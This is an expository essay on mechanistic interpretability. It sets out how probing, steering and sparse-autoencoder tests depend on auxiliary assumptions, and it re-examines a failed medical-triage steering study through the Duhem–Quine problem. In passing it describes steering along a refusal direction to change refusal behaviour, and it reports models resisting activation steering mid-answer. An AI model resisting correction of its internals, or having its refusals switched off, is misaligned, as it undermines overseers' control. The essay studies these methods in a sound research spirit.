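# Why a failed interpretability test may not refute the claim: auxiliary assumptions and the Duhem–Quine problem

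## How probing and steering tests work, and what they assume

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers might claim, for example, that a language model (a network trained to predict text) uses one particular internal signal to decide whether a medical case is urgent. They then test the claim by reading the signal or altering it. If the test fails, the claim may be false, or the researchers may have looked in the wrong place, altered the network too much or measured the wrong thing. They cannot tell which from the failure alone. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. An experiment never tests a hypothesis by itself, only together with assumptions about how the experiment works. In this report, the core claim is the statement under test, and an auxiliary assumption is anything else that must be true for the core claim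 to predict the result.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of d numbers for each token. This list is called the activation, written h, and is a point in d-dimensional space. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model often studied in this literature, has 26 layers and a d of 2,304. Training sets the weights that turn one layer's activations into the next layer's, and nobody decides in advance what any of the numbers will mean.

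Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing what came before. That running total is the residual stream. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activation after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP part (a multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms each token's activation separately. Because both parts add their outputs to the activation, information written at layer 3 is still there at layer 20 unless something in between cancels it. For the same reason, a researcher who adds a vector at layer 10 changes what every later layer receives.

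### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. A linear probe has a weight vector w and a threshold. It multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w, sums the products to get w·h, and outputs "urgent" if the sum exceeds the threshold. Researchers fit w on labelled examples and measure accuracy on new ones.

High probe accuracy is evidence that the activation contains information about the property, but a flexible probe can also score well by memorising. To check for this, Barez and colleagues recommend a control devised by Hewitt and Liang, who trained the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracted its accuracy from that of the real probe. Controls like this do not show that the network uses the information.

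A probe can recover information that a network does not use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small network that takes three whole numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the network returns the value of the middle unit. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly, even though that unit has no effect on the output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also distinguishes the information a network contains from the information it uses, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists the fact that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables as a standing weakness of the method.

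### Patching and steering

Researchers test whether a network uses information by intervening on its activations. In patching, they replace an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another. The first unit of the small adding network holds 3 when the input is (1, 2, 3) and 9 when the input is (4, 5, 6). If researchers put the 9 into the first run, the output stays at 6, because no later part of the network uses that unit. A network that computed i + j and then added k would return 9 + 3 = 12. Geiger and colleagues propose a general test that compares the patched network's output with the output of the hypothesised algorithm under the same replacement.

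The null result in the toy network is correct, as anyone can confirm by looking at the weights, but this check isn't possible in a model with billions of weights.

Steering adds a vector v to the activation h, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector is usually a difference of class means, such as the average activation on urgent cases minus the average on non-urgent cases. Barez and colleagues use refusal as their example of a success. Arditi and colleagues (2024) built such a vector from prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers, and found that intervening along it strongly changed refusal behaviour.

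Researchers can also remove a direction and check whether the model performs worse. In the simplest version, they subtract from h its component along the probe's w. Elazar and colleagues (2021) did this repeatedly until linear probes could no longer find the property, then compared the drop in performance with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports that they found no correlation between ordinary probe accuracy and the property's importance to the task.

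A model can pass a probing test and fail a steering test. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that probes were informative at the chosen layers of two models that handle images and text, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Intervening on a single direction produced an effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon, but in BAGEL the effect was −7.3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Removing a larger subspace from BAGEL did no selective damage either. The paper interprets BAGEL's information as entangled with the model's general capacity rather than absent. The probe result supports the claim that the information is present, but not the stronger claim that BAGEL uses a separable direction.

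### Directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Adding one vector makes sense only if the property corresponds to a direction in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode features (the properties they represent) in this way, as directions or linear subspaces, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum:

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here each v is a feature's direction and each a is how strongly that feature is present. The claim has a strong version that covers all features and a weak version that covers only some. Barez and colleagues call the claim a useful approximation and cite many counterexamples.

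A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Networks seem to represent many more features than that, so the features' directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that trained toy networks do learn. Any two of these unit-length directions have a dot product of −1/2. If only feature 2 is present, at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and readings along the other two give −1/2. A later unit that sets negative numbers to zero removes the false readings.

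Steering towards feature 1 with α = 2 raises the reading for feature 1 to 3/2, as intended, but it also lowers the reading for feature 2 from 1 to 0. The resulting output reflects both changes.

Overlap can also make linear probes fail. Shi and colleagues store two rarely active on/off features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. No linear readout can recover more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A simple nonlinear readout recovers nearly all of it. So a low linear-probe score does not show that a feature is missing.

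A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to pull overlapping features apart. It converts h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds h as a sum of the few dictionary directions whose entries are not. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of the entries in z:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and λ sets how hard the penalty presses. To steer with an SAE, researchers fix one entry of z at a chosen value, which pushes the activation along that entry's direction. Nothing in the training objective refers to what the original network uses, and the dictionary depends partly on the choice of its size. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, point to a finding by Leask and colleagues that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data.

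### A steering test written out as an argument

Suppose researchers compute v at some layer from urgent and non-urgent cases. They add αv while the model processes non-urgent cases, and count how often it recommends emergency care. Their reasoning has these premises:

- C (core claim): the model uses direction v for property P, meaning that its output on P depends on the activation's value along v.
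- A1 (layer): the chosen layer is one at which the model uses v.
- A2 (isolation): v captures P and little else.
- A3 (linearity): the encoding of P is near enough linear that adding αv amounts to changing P.
- A4 (processable activation): later layers can process h + αv much as they process ordinary activations.
- A5 (no compensation): nothing downstream cancels the change.
- A6 (measurement): the output measure detects the change if it happens.
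- Prediction: adding αv shifts the measured output towards P.

The prediction follows only from all seven premises together. If any one of A1 to A6 is false, C can be true while the measured output does not move. The strength α has no premise of its own because A4 and A6 both depend on it. A value that is too small produces no detectable effect (A6), and one that is too large produces an activation unlike any the later layers have received (A4).

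Failures of A1 are easy to produce. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to redirect completions from "London" to "Paris". Steering at the middle layer, a common default, did nothing in either of two models, but steering at a layer picked by a diagnostic measure worked in both. The measure is the share of prompts on which applying the model's final output map to an intermediate layer's activation gives the right answer. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, that share was zero for all five families of prompts Billa studied, although a nonlinear probe recovered more than 70% of the answers. Billa interprets this as nonlinear encoding, in which case the wrong layer (A1) and the wrong geometry (A3) would be the same fault here. I think that goes a little too far, because the measure, as Billa describes it, checks only one linear map, and the answers might have been linearly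 readable along directions that map ignores.

A2 may fail whenever v comes from a difference of means, because the subtraction keeps everything that differs between the two sets of examples. If the urgent cases are also longer, or mention ambulances more often, v also encodes length and mentions of ambulances. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) found across 36 datasets of model behaviours that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed the same way. When the differences point in many directions, their average represents each of them poorly. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple to capture the behaviour (a failure of A3), but the evidence is correlational and fits about as well with a v that includes unrelated differences such as length.

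Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) discuss A4 in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They call the realism of altered activations a "fundamental assumption" of causal interventions and say it often goes untested. They mention experiments that multiply feature values by as much as 15.

The evidence on compensation (A5) began with removals. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, deleted the output of one attention layer and found that another layer made up part of the loss. It looked as if the network were repairing itself. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a plainer account. They studied four models giving true-or-false verdicts on factual statements, and in each found one or two "core" neurons that carry over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the core signal they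 turned it down by degrees, from its normal value (λ = +1) to the value it takes for the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured what each of 81 downstream directions contributed to the verdict at each setting. The contribution followed a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

with a slope reliably different from zero in 68 of the 81. In 52 of those the slope was negative. These directions are counterweights: they push against the core signal in ordinary operation, and when the signal weakens, so does their opposition. No component has to notice any damage.

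If that is right, compensation grows in proportion to the steered signal and should shrink its effect without eliminating it. Consistent with this, swapping the core to its opposite value still removed 53 to 57% of the total effect, even with the counterweights included. However, Ahmad and colleagues counted neurons as cores only if they had a measurable effect, so their selection would have excluded any signal that was fully cancelled.

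Compensation can also be visible in a model's output. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic. Some models broke off mid-answer, with words such as "wait, that's not right", and returned to the question while the steering was still on. Llama-3.3-70B did so at a rate of 3.8%, and smaller models did so less often. That rate is too low to explain a test in which steering has almost no effect, although it excludes any compensation that happens without such a phrase.

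A6 can fail in mundane ways. If researchers count only recommendations of emergency care, they miss a model's shift from "wait two weeks" to "see a doctor tomorrow". Averages can also hide effects. Braun notes that steering often works on some inputs and backfires on others, and the two effects can cancel out in the mean.

Papers rarely state such premises. Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims; six discussed them in part and four not at all. They also report finding no such section in a further 30 papers, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, which were unlikely to show whether the main text had one. Most of the assumptions Lin and Liu want disclosed support the inference from an observed effect to a claimed mechanism. One of their warnings concerns the inference from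 no effect to no mechanism. If researchers delete the information a probe has found and behaviour stays the same, that information may be spread more widely through the network than the deletion reached.

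## A failed intervention and its competing explanations

In the urgency example, the prediction depended on six auxiliary assumptions as well as the core claim. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a real test much like it, in which most of the interventions failed. The test used 400 short patient descriptions, or vignettes. A physician wrote 200, and the other 200 were de-identified messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians labelled 144 of the 400 as hazards, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and 256 as benign.

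Two language models then triaged the vignettes. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct is a general-purpose model from Alibaba with 28 layers. Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, passes its computation through a layer of named concepts that users can turn up or down. A keyword parser searched the models' free-text replies for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor". By that measure, Qwen caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and Steerling caught 51 (35%).

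Linear probes on Qwen's activations did far better. The best one, at layer 23, reached an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning it scored a random hazard above a random benign case 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues subtract 45% from 98% and report a 53-point gap between the model's internal knowledge and its output. This mixes two scales, because AUROC measures ranking and the 45% is a hit rate at one cut-off. Accuracy is a fairer comparison, and it was 96% for the probe and 70% for Qwen's replies. That gap is still large, and it suggests the core claim that Qwen has hazard information its replies could depend on. If so, strengthening that information should make Qwen catch hazards it had missed.

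### What the interventions did

In Steerling, Basu and colleagues picked the 20 concepts that best separated caught hazards from missed ones and set them to fixed values between 0 and 1. In Qwen, they trained an SAE at layer 14, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and fixed the top 20 at their average level for caught hazards or twice that level. They also subtracted the mean activation on missed hazards from the mean on caught hazards, scaled the difference to length 1, and added it at layer 22 or 23. They call the layer-22 version activation patching, although it adds a vector instead of swapping in activations from another run.

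| Intervention | Misses corrected | Catches lost | Random control (corrected; lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, 20 hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 of 85; 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, 20 SAE features clamped at layer 14 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 79; 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | none reported |
| Qwen, vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | none reported |
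| Qwen, vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 of 79; 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | none (computing budget ran out) |

The Steerling row covers only the physician-written vignettes. Contrary to what the core claim would predict, hazard concepts did no better there than random ones (p = 0.84), and the setting the paper lists as best was 0, which switches the hazard concepts off.

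The vector at layer 23 is the only partial success. At strength 5 it gained a net 10 cases, while a random direction lost a net 6, so it probably has some effect. But Basu and colleagues computed the vector from the same cases they tested it on, and they don't report how many false alarms the steered runs produced. A vector that made Qwen more likely to raise an alarm about every patient would produce the same result.

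### The explanations in the paper

Basu and colleagues offer a separate explanation for each intervention:

- Steerling: 99.92% of concept activations are below 0.01, so changing them has little effect on the output.
- SAE features: later layers compensate for a change made at a single layer.
- Layer-22 vector: the model's encoding of hazards is distributed, and one direction captures only part of it.
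- Layer-23 vector: whether the model acts on a hazard depends on several independent factors.

All four explanations appear in the discussion section, after the results. By contrast, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a study of models' written reasoning, specified beforehand a check that the apparatus for its steering experiment had to pass. The check failed, and the researchers declared the result uninterpretable in either direction.

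An explanation offered after the result can still be right, but the one for Steerling conflicts with the data. If the concepts hardly matter, setting 20 random ones to zero should change almost nothing, especially since the average concept activation is about 0.0001. Yet 55 of 132 verdicts flipped. Chance is a likelier cause. The baseline replies were randomly sampled, and if the steered replies were too, a tiny change could have produced different text. Sampling a second set of unsteered replies would have shown how many verdicts flip without steering.

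Steerling may also have had no hazard knowledge to release. It flagged 35% of hazards and 30% of benign cases, so it barely distinguished between them, and Basu and colleagues report no probe on its activations. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes the model as a base model and attributes over 84% of the contribution to its output to concepts. That figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that concepts contribute negligibly, though it includes about 100,000 concepts that the model discovered itself as well as the roughly 33,000 named ones that the triage study could steer.

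Compensation has some support from other experiments on self-repair, but the argument for it here is weak. Basu and colleagues write that information can bypass any single layer through the residual stream. But the SAE edit changed the stream itself, so later layers would have to cancel it, and they do not always cancel such edits in this model. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) reports an experiment on the same Qwen model after fine-tuning (further training) on bad medical advice had made it give malicious answers. Deleting ten SAE features at layer 15 alone significantly reduced the rate of those answers. Triage is a different behaviour, so later layers could still have cancelled the edit in that case.

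The evidence for distributed encoding comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final output map to earlier layers to see which words they would predict. Words such as "ambulance" never ranked near the top, even for hazards that Qwen caught. But the lens was applied at the last token of the prompt, where the model is predicting the first word of its reply, and few replies would begin with "ambulance". The explanation that several independent factors were involved would explain almost any partial success.

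### Rival readings

Clamping SAE features changed no verdicts, even when the features were random. This is suspicious because clamping replaced Qwen's layer-14 activation with the SAE's reconstruction of it. Reconstructions are rarely exact, so one would expect the swap alone to change a few verdicts. The code may never have applied the edit, or the reconstruction may have been very good, but the paper does not report its error. Running the same code on a feature with a known effect would help show whether the edit was applied, but Basu and colleagues report no such positive control.

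Even if the code worked, the SAE was poor by current standards. It had 16,384 features and was trained on 62,662 activations, fewer than four per feature. About 1,455 features were active on each token, which is hardly sparse. The SAEs from *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, which have 131,072 features and were trained on 500 million activations, were public by September 2025, although Basu and colleagues say that no ready-made SAE existed for this model. A good SAE might have failed too, because of how Basu and colleagues chose the target values. If the activations for missed hazards already contain the hazard information, as the probe result suggests, the hazard features may already be near the values they were clamped to.

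The choice of layer 14 may also explain the failure, but the probe results give this explanation only weak support. The researchers chose layer 14 because it was the middle layer, and the probes peaked at layer 23. However, probe AUROC was only slightly higher at layer 23 (0.982) than at layer 14 (0.970), and *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that the best layer for probing need not be the best for steering.

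The choice of vector may matter more. The steering vectors separate caught hazards from missed ones, and the layer-23 vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction that separates hazards from benign cases. The tests didn't steer along that hazard direction or along the probe's weights, which differ from a difference of class means, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains. The steering strength may also have been too low, because corrections were still rising at 10, the highest strength tested.

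The failure may also be partly due to the parser, which mislabeled some replies. The prompt told the models that a care coordinator had shared the message, so a sensible reply might be "contact the patient's healthcare provider". The keyword list had "call your doctor" and "contact your provider" but no third-person equivalents. A refined parser raised Qwen's baseline sensitivity from 0.451 to 0.729, cutting misses from 79 to 39. Basu and colleagues used the labels to build the vectors as well as to score replies. Their argument that the flaw doesn't bias the measured effects, because it affects steered and unsteered replies equally, would hold if they had used the labels only for scoring. About half of the "missed" group were replies that did recommend action, so the vectors may partly encode the difference between two ways of phrasing the same advice, and some of the 19 corrections may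 be changes of wording.

All of these readings leave the core claim standing. The remaining one rejects it, holding that Qwen never used what the probe found. Probes already reached an AUROC of 0.96 at layer 0, before the model had done much processing, which suggests that vocabulary alone nearly separates the classes. The origin of the vignettes also helps separate them, since the physician-written half contains 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases are real messages. A classifier that knew only which half a case came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe must have picked up more than that, but not necessarily anything that Qwen relies on when it writes a reply. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found such a mismatch in a truth probe, where the SAE features most aligned with the probe's weights changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often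 as features chosen with the help of activation statistics.

Each reading makes a prediction that an experiment could check. The paper's explanations for the two vectors share a row because they make the same prediction.

| Reading | Experiment | Result that would count against it | Run in the triage study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling's concepts barely affect output | Steer a concept with an obvious effect, such as the topic of the text | The text changes topic | No |
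| Later layers compensate | Follow the SAE edit from layer 14 to layer 27 | The edit reaches the last layer undiminished | No |
| Distributed encoding, or several factors | Steer along 1, 2, 5 and 10 directions at once | Corrections do not rise with the number of directions | No |
| The code never applied the SAE edit | Positive control with a feature of known effect | The control works | No |
| Poor SAE | Repeat with the public SAE | Still no effect | No |
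| Wrong layer | Repeat the clamp at every layer | No effect at any layer | No |
| Vector too weak | Go beyond strength 10, with random vectors alongside | Corrections level off, or random vectors match them | Partly: strengths up to 10, random vectors up to 5 |
| Wrong vector | Steer along the hazard-minus-benign direction | No better than random | No |
| Faulty parser | Rebuild the vectors from refined labels and rescore the steered replies | The effects stay the same | Only on unsteered replies |
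| Qwen does not use the probed information | Erase the hazard direction and, for comparison, random ones | Erasing the hazard direction costs more catches | No |

Several of these checks would take little work. Rescoring needs no new model runs if the steered replies are among the outputs that Basu and colleagues have made public. Until someone does the checks, the study doesn't show why the intervention failed. Its conclusion that the results suggest "fundamental limitations" of this kind of steering depends on most of the competing explanations being false.

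More checks can rule out some explanations for a failed intervention but may not settle which one is right. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct Llama-3.1-8B's errors on medical exam questions that it usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe separated these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, modestly above the 66.7% from always guessing the larger class. None of 29 steering configurations reliably improved the answers. Liu then tested many of the possible reasons for the failure. Steering towards refusal worked, so the code was applying its edits. Steering changed between 38% and 56% of answers, so the edits affected the output. Steering at several layers, steering along the probe's own weights and matching the sampling temperature did not help either. Erasing the error direction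 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions had almost no effect. Liu still leaves two explanations open. The direction may overlap with others that the model needs for reasoning, or it may itself be a necessary part of correct reasoning.

### A steering effect that depended on format

In a second case, steering became less effective when the prompt's format changed. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model as in the triage study, as it navigated live websites. At each step the model had to choose from a list of available actions, and 32.6% of its 2,071 choices were not on the list. Steering along a probe's direction at layer 17 corrected 85.4% of these hallucinated actions and broke 7% of valid ones. When the researchers reformatted the list from JSON to numbered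 lines, the same vector at the same strength corrected 58.1%.

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the direction mixes hallucination with prompt format, which would be a failure of isolation (A2). Another possible explanation is that the intervention was too weak. In the new format, the correction rate was still rising at a strength of 40, the highest they report for it, so a stronger intervention might have recovered some of the loss.

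Aghzal and colleagues scaled their vectors to length 1, as the triage study did, but their layer-17 vector worked best at strength 40 in the original format, four times the triage study's maximum. The layers and tasks differ, so the scales may not match exactly. But if they had tested only the numbered list and stopped at strength 10, they would have corrected 19.4% of the hallucinations, less than the 24% of misses that the best triage vector corrected. They might then have drawn a similarly pessimistic conclusion about a direction that can correct 85%.

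## What a failed test refutes: Duhem, Quine and their critics

The failed interventions in the triage study left at least ten competing explanations, and only one of them rejected the core claim. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, explained in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) why experiments leave scientists in this position. Write H for the hypothesis under test, A for all the auxiliary assumptions joined together, and O for the observation they predict. Then the reasoning runs:

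- If H and A are both true, O occurs.
- O does not occur.
- So H and A are not both true.

The argument is valid, but it gives no reason to reject H rather than A. The seven premises of the steering test for urgency can be true or false in 128 combinations. A failed prediction excludes only the combination in which all seven are true. The core claim is true in 63 of the remaining 127.

Gillies (1995) points out in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* that some hypotheses escape the problem. Kepler's first law says that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and enough observed positions that fit no such ellipse would refute it. Newton's first law, that a body keeps its velocity unless a force acts on it, is harder to refute, because if a body speeds up for no visible reason, a physicist can always suppose that an unseen force is acting. Claims about neural networks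 differ in a similar way. Anyone can train a linear probe at layer 23 and check whether it ranks hazards above benign cases. But the claim that the model uses the information the probe reads predicts nothing without added assumptions about layers, vectors and output measures.

Scientists have been both right and wrong about what to blame for a failed prediction. In the 1840s Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier blamed the auxiliary assumption that there were only seven planets, and calculated where an eighth would have to be. Astronomers found Neptune within a degree of the predicted position. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury's closest point to the Sun was advancing slightly too fast, but nobody could find it. This time the fault was in Newton's theory, although the discrepancy was only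 about 41 arcseconds per century and looked like something a small change to an auxiliary would fix. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's theory, gave 42.89 arcseconds, within the error of the measurement.

Duhem thought "good sense" should limit how long scientists defend a theory by changing its auxiliary assumptions. His best-known example is Léon Foucault's finding that light travels more slowly in water than in air, when the particle theory of light predicted the opposite. Duhem argued that the theory's defenders could still have changed their assumptions about how matter acts on light particles. But Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had defended the theory for years by adding and altering auxiliary assumptions, gave it up after Foucault's experiment, and Duhem thought that holding out longer would have shown a lack of good sense. Good sense is hard to turn into a procedure.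 The astronomers who searched in vain for Vulcan were also being sensible, because positing an unseen planet had recently led to the discovery of Neptune.

### Quine's stronger thesis

Duhem had confined his argument to physics. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to everything people believe, including mathematics and logic. He held that a person can keep any statement "come what may" by changing enough of the others. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, and then sees none there, can give up the belief, or can decide that they are on a different street or hallucinating. Quine did not think it sensible to save the belief in these ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he thought people normally change as little as they can, starting with the beliefs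 that matter least to them. He attributed this to human psychology and practical convenience.

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum charged that this thesis is either trivial or unproved. Laudan (1990) sets out the two readings in *Demystifying Underdetermination*. On the trivial reading, keeping a statement only means making it logically compatible with the evidence, which anyone can do by dropping, and not replacing, the auxiliary that led to the false prediction. On the more ambitious reading, there is always a replacement auxiliary that, together with the threatened statement, implies what scientists observed. Nobody has proved that a non-trivial replacement always exists, and according to Laudan, Quine himself conceded this for a time around 1962.

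Deleting an auxiliary can also remove support for the core claim. Suppose researchers respond to a failed steering test by dropping the assumption that later layers can process altered activations (A4). The failure then no longer counts against their claim. But Arditi and colleagues' success with the refusal direction depended on the same assumption, so the core claim about refusal no longer predicts that success either. Laudan argues that a theory stripped of its auxiliaries loses the support it had from successful predictions. Researchers can avoid this by dropping A4 only for the failed test, but then they need to explain, with independent evidence, what made that test different.

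Quine also allowed that someone could save the belief about Elm Street by using the name "Elm Street" for a different street. Laudan objects that this keeps the words but gives up the belief. Researchers can do something similar with the word "represents". They might claim that a model represents urgency, meaning that it uses information about urgency. After a failed steering test, they might still say that it represents urgency, but now mean only that a probe can find that information. This second claim may well be true, but it isn't the one they tested.

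Laudan mainly objects that Quine's arguments concern what is logically possible, while scientists want to know what is reasonable. It is logically possible to blame the choice of layer after every failed steering test, but doing so becomes less reasonable with each layer tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Quine's behalf that standards of reasonableness are beliefs that people can revise, so Laudan cannot take them for granted. That may be a good reply in a debate about knowledge in general, but it matters less in a dispute over a steering test, because both sides usually accept the same standards. For instance, they would agree that a positive control is evidence about whether the method works.

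### Rival explanations that fit the same evidence

Duhem's argument about premises concerns what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls holist underdetermination, in which a prediction fails and the evidence does not settle which premise to give up. In contrastive underdetermination, several rival theories fit the same evidence equally well, which can happen without a failed prediction. Solving one problem would not solve the other. For example, researchers who knew which premise to reject might still find that several replacements fit the data.

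In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated contrastive underdetermination in networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways. It could work out "at least one" and "not both" and require both to hold, or it could work out "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first" and require either. These algorithms have different intermediate steps, so one might expect to find out which one the network uses by examining its insides.

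The researchers examined the network in two ways. They first listed every subnetwork, or circuit, and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these 85, they then looked for ways to label the units as logic gates that were consistent with the units' activations. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

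In their second method, Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm and looked for groups of units that behaved like its intermediate steps under patching, which is the kind of test Geiger and colleagues proposed. Méloux's team tried only two algorithms on this network. Both achieved perfect scores, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

The researchers then trained many more networks of this kind on various logic gates. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. (These figures leave out networks where the search found none.) No network had exactly one interpretation by the first method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one by the second. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline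 levelled off after four gates. Listing every circuit in a larger network is not feasible, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of one they trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s.

These counts probably exaggerate the real disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, but a network might compute the same step twice, and then both explanations would be correct. It is harder to dismiss the finding that two different algorithms both passed a perfect patching test. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might behave differently, and the decline with added tasks gives some reason to hope so. In Laudan's terms, their result supports the weaker claim that a well-supported theory can have an equally well-supported rival, not the claim that every rival is equally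 good.

The result also matters for failed tests, because when an algorithm fits a network in many places, failing to find it in one place is little evidence about the others. The searches also used quite restricted ways of matching units to gates. A theorem on nonlinear maps, discussed later, concerns what happens without such restrictions.

### Testing the auxiliaries separately

Duhem treated auxiliary assumptions as premises, and one false premise is enough to make an argument unsound. On that view, arguments from steering tests would be unsound if any of their premises were false, and some almost certainly are if taken literally, including A3, since the linear representation hypothesis is at best an approximation. Dethier, in *How to do things with theory*, argues that auxiliaries are usually more like instruments than premises. An instrument has to be reliable for its task rather than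 true, so a thermometer that would fail on the surface of the Sun can still show whether it is freezing outside.

One of Dethier's examples is an early test of Newton's theory of gravity against that of Christiaan Huygens. The two theories implied different shapes for the Earth, and therefore different strengths of gravity at different latitudes. Experimenters measured gravity with pendulums, using the equation

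a = 4π²l / T²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity, l the pendulum's length and T its period. The equation is false, because the period also depends on how widely the pendulum swings. But the error is negligible for small swings, and Huygens told his experimenters to keep the swings small.

In another example, the test can succeed only if the auxiliary is false. Biologists sometimes test whether carrying two different versions of a gene gives an animal an advantage. They start from the Hardy–Weinberg model, which predicts that if the two versions have frequencies p and q, a share 2pq of the next generation will carry both. The model assumes no natural selection, so if the biologists' hypothesis is right, the model is wrong about that population. It is still useful as a control, because finding many more animals with both versions than it predicts is evidence for the advantage.

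If Dethier is right, researchers who run a steering test need to know whether adding αv is a good enough approximation for this property, at this layer and this strength, but not whether the network encodes everything linearly. Dethier describes two ways to check an approximation like this. One is to use the same tool for the same task in another setting, and the other is to do the same task with a different tool. A positive control is a check of the first kind, but it only covers cases similar enough to the control. For example, Liu's success in steering towards refusal did not show that one fixed vector can correct errors in medical reasoning, which the model may encode in a much more complicated way.

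Dethier does not claim to eliminate Duhem's problem. An experiment still tests the tools along with the hypothesis, and an unreliable tool can produce a null result. But researchers can often establish that a tool is reliable in one setting without first showing that a whole theory is true. How well they can separate the tool from the hypothesis depends on the case.

Particle physicists have gone a long way towards separating them. Mättig and Stöltzner (2018), in *Model Choice and Crucial Tests*, surveyed and interviewed physicists before and after the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, and argue that Duhem's problem was manageable there. In principle, the defenders of a rival theory can make it fit any observation by replacing an awkward auxiliary, say A₃, with a more convenient one, A₃*. They couldn't plausibly do this in the Higgs search, because physicists had tested each auxiliary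 under many conditions and checked how uncertain it was. They did some of these tests before building the Large Hadron Collider and others with the collider itself. So the rival theory had to use the same auxiliaries as everyone else, and its prediction failed.

The earlier searches for the Higgs are a closer parallel to a failed steering test, because they found nothing. The Large Electron–Positron Collider began operating in 1989 and never produced a significant Higgs signal. Physicists knew it would have detected a Higgs boson with a mass of up to 114.4 GeV (a unit of mass in particle physics), so they ruled out masses up to that limit and kept looking above it. They eventually found the particle at about 125 GeV. An interpretability study with a null result could likewise state the smallest effect it would have detected and the layers and strengths it covered. The triage study couldn't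 have done this for its SAE intervention, because that intervention had no positive control.

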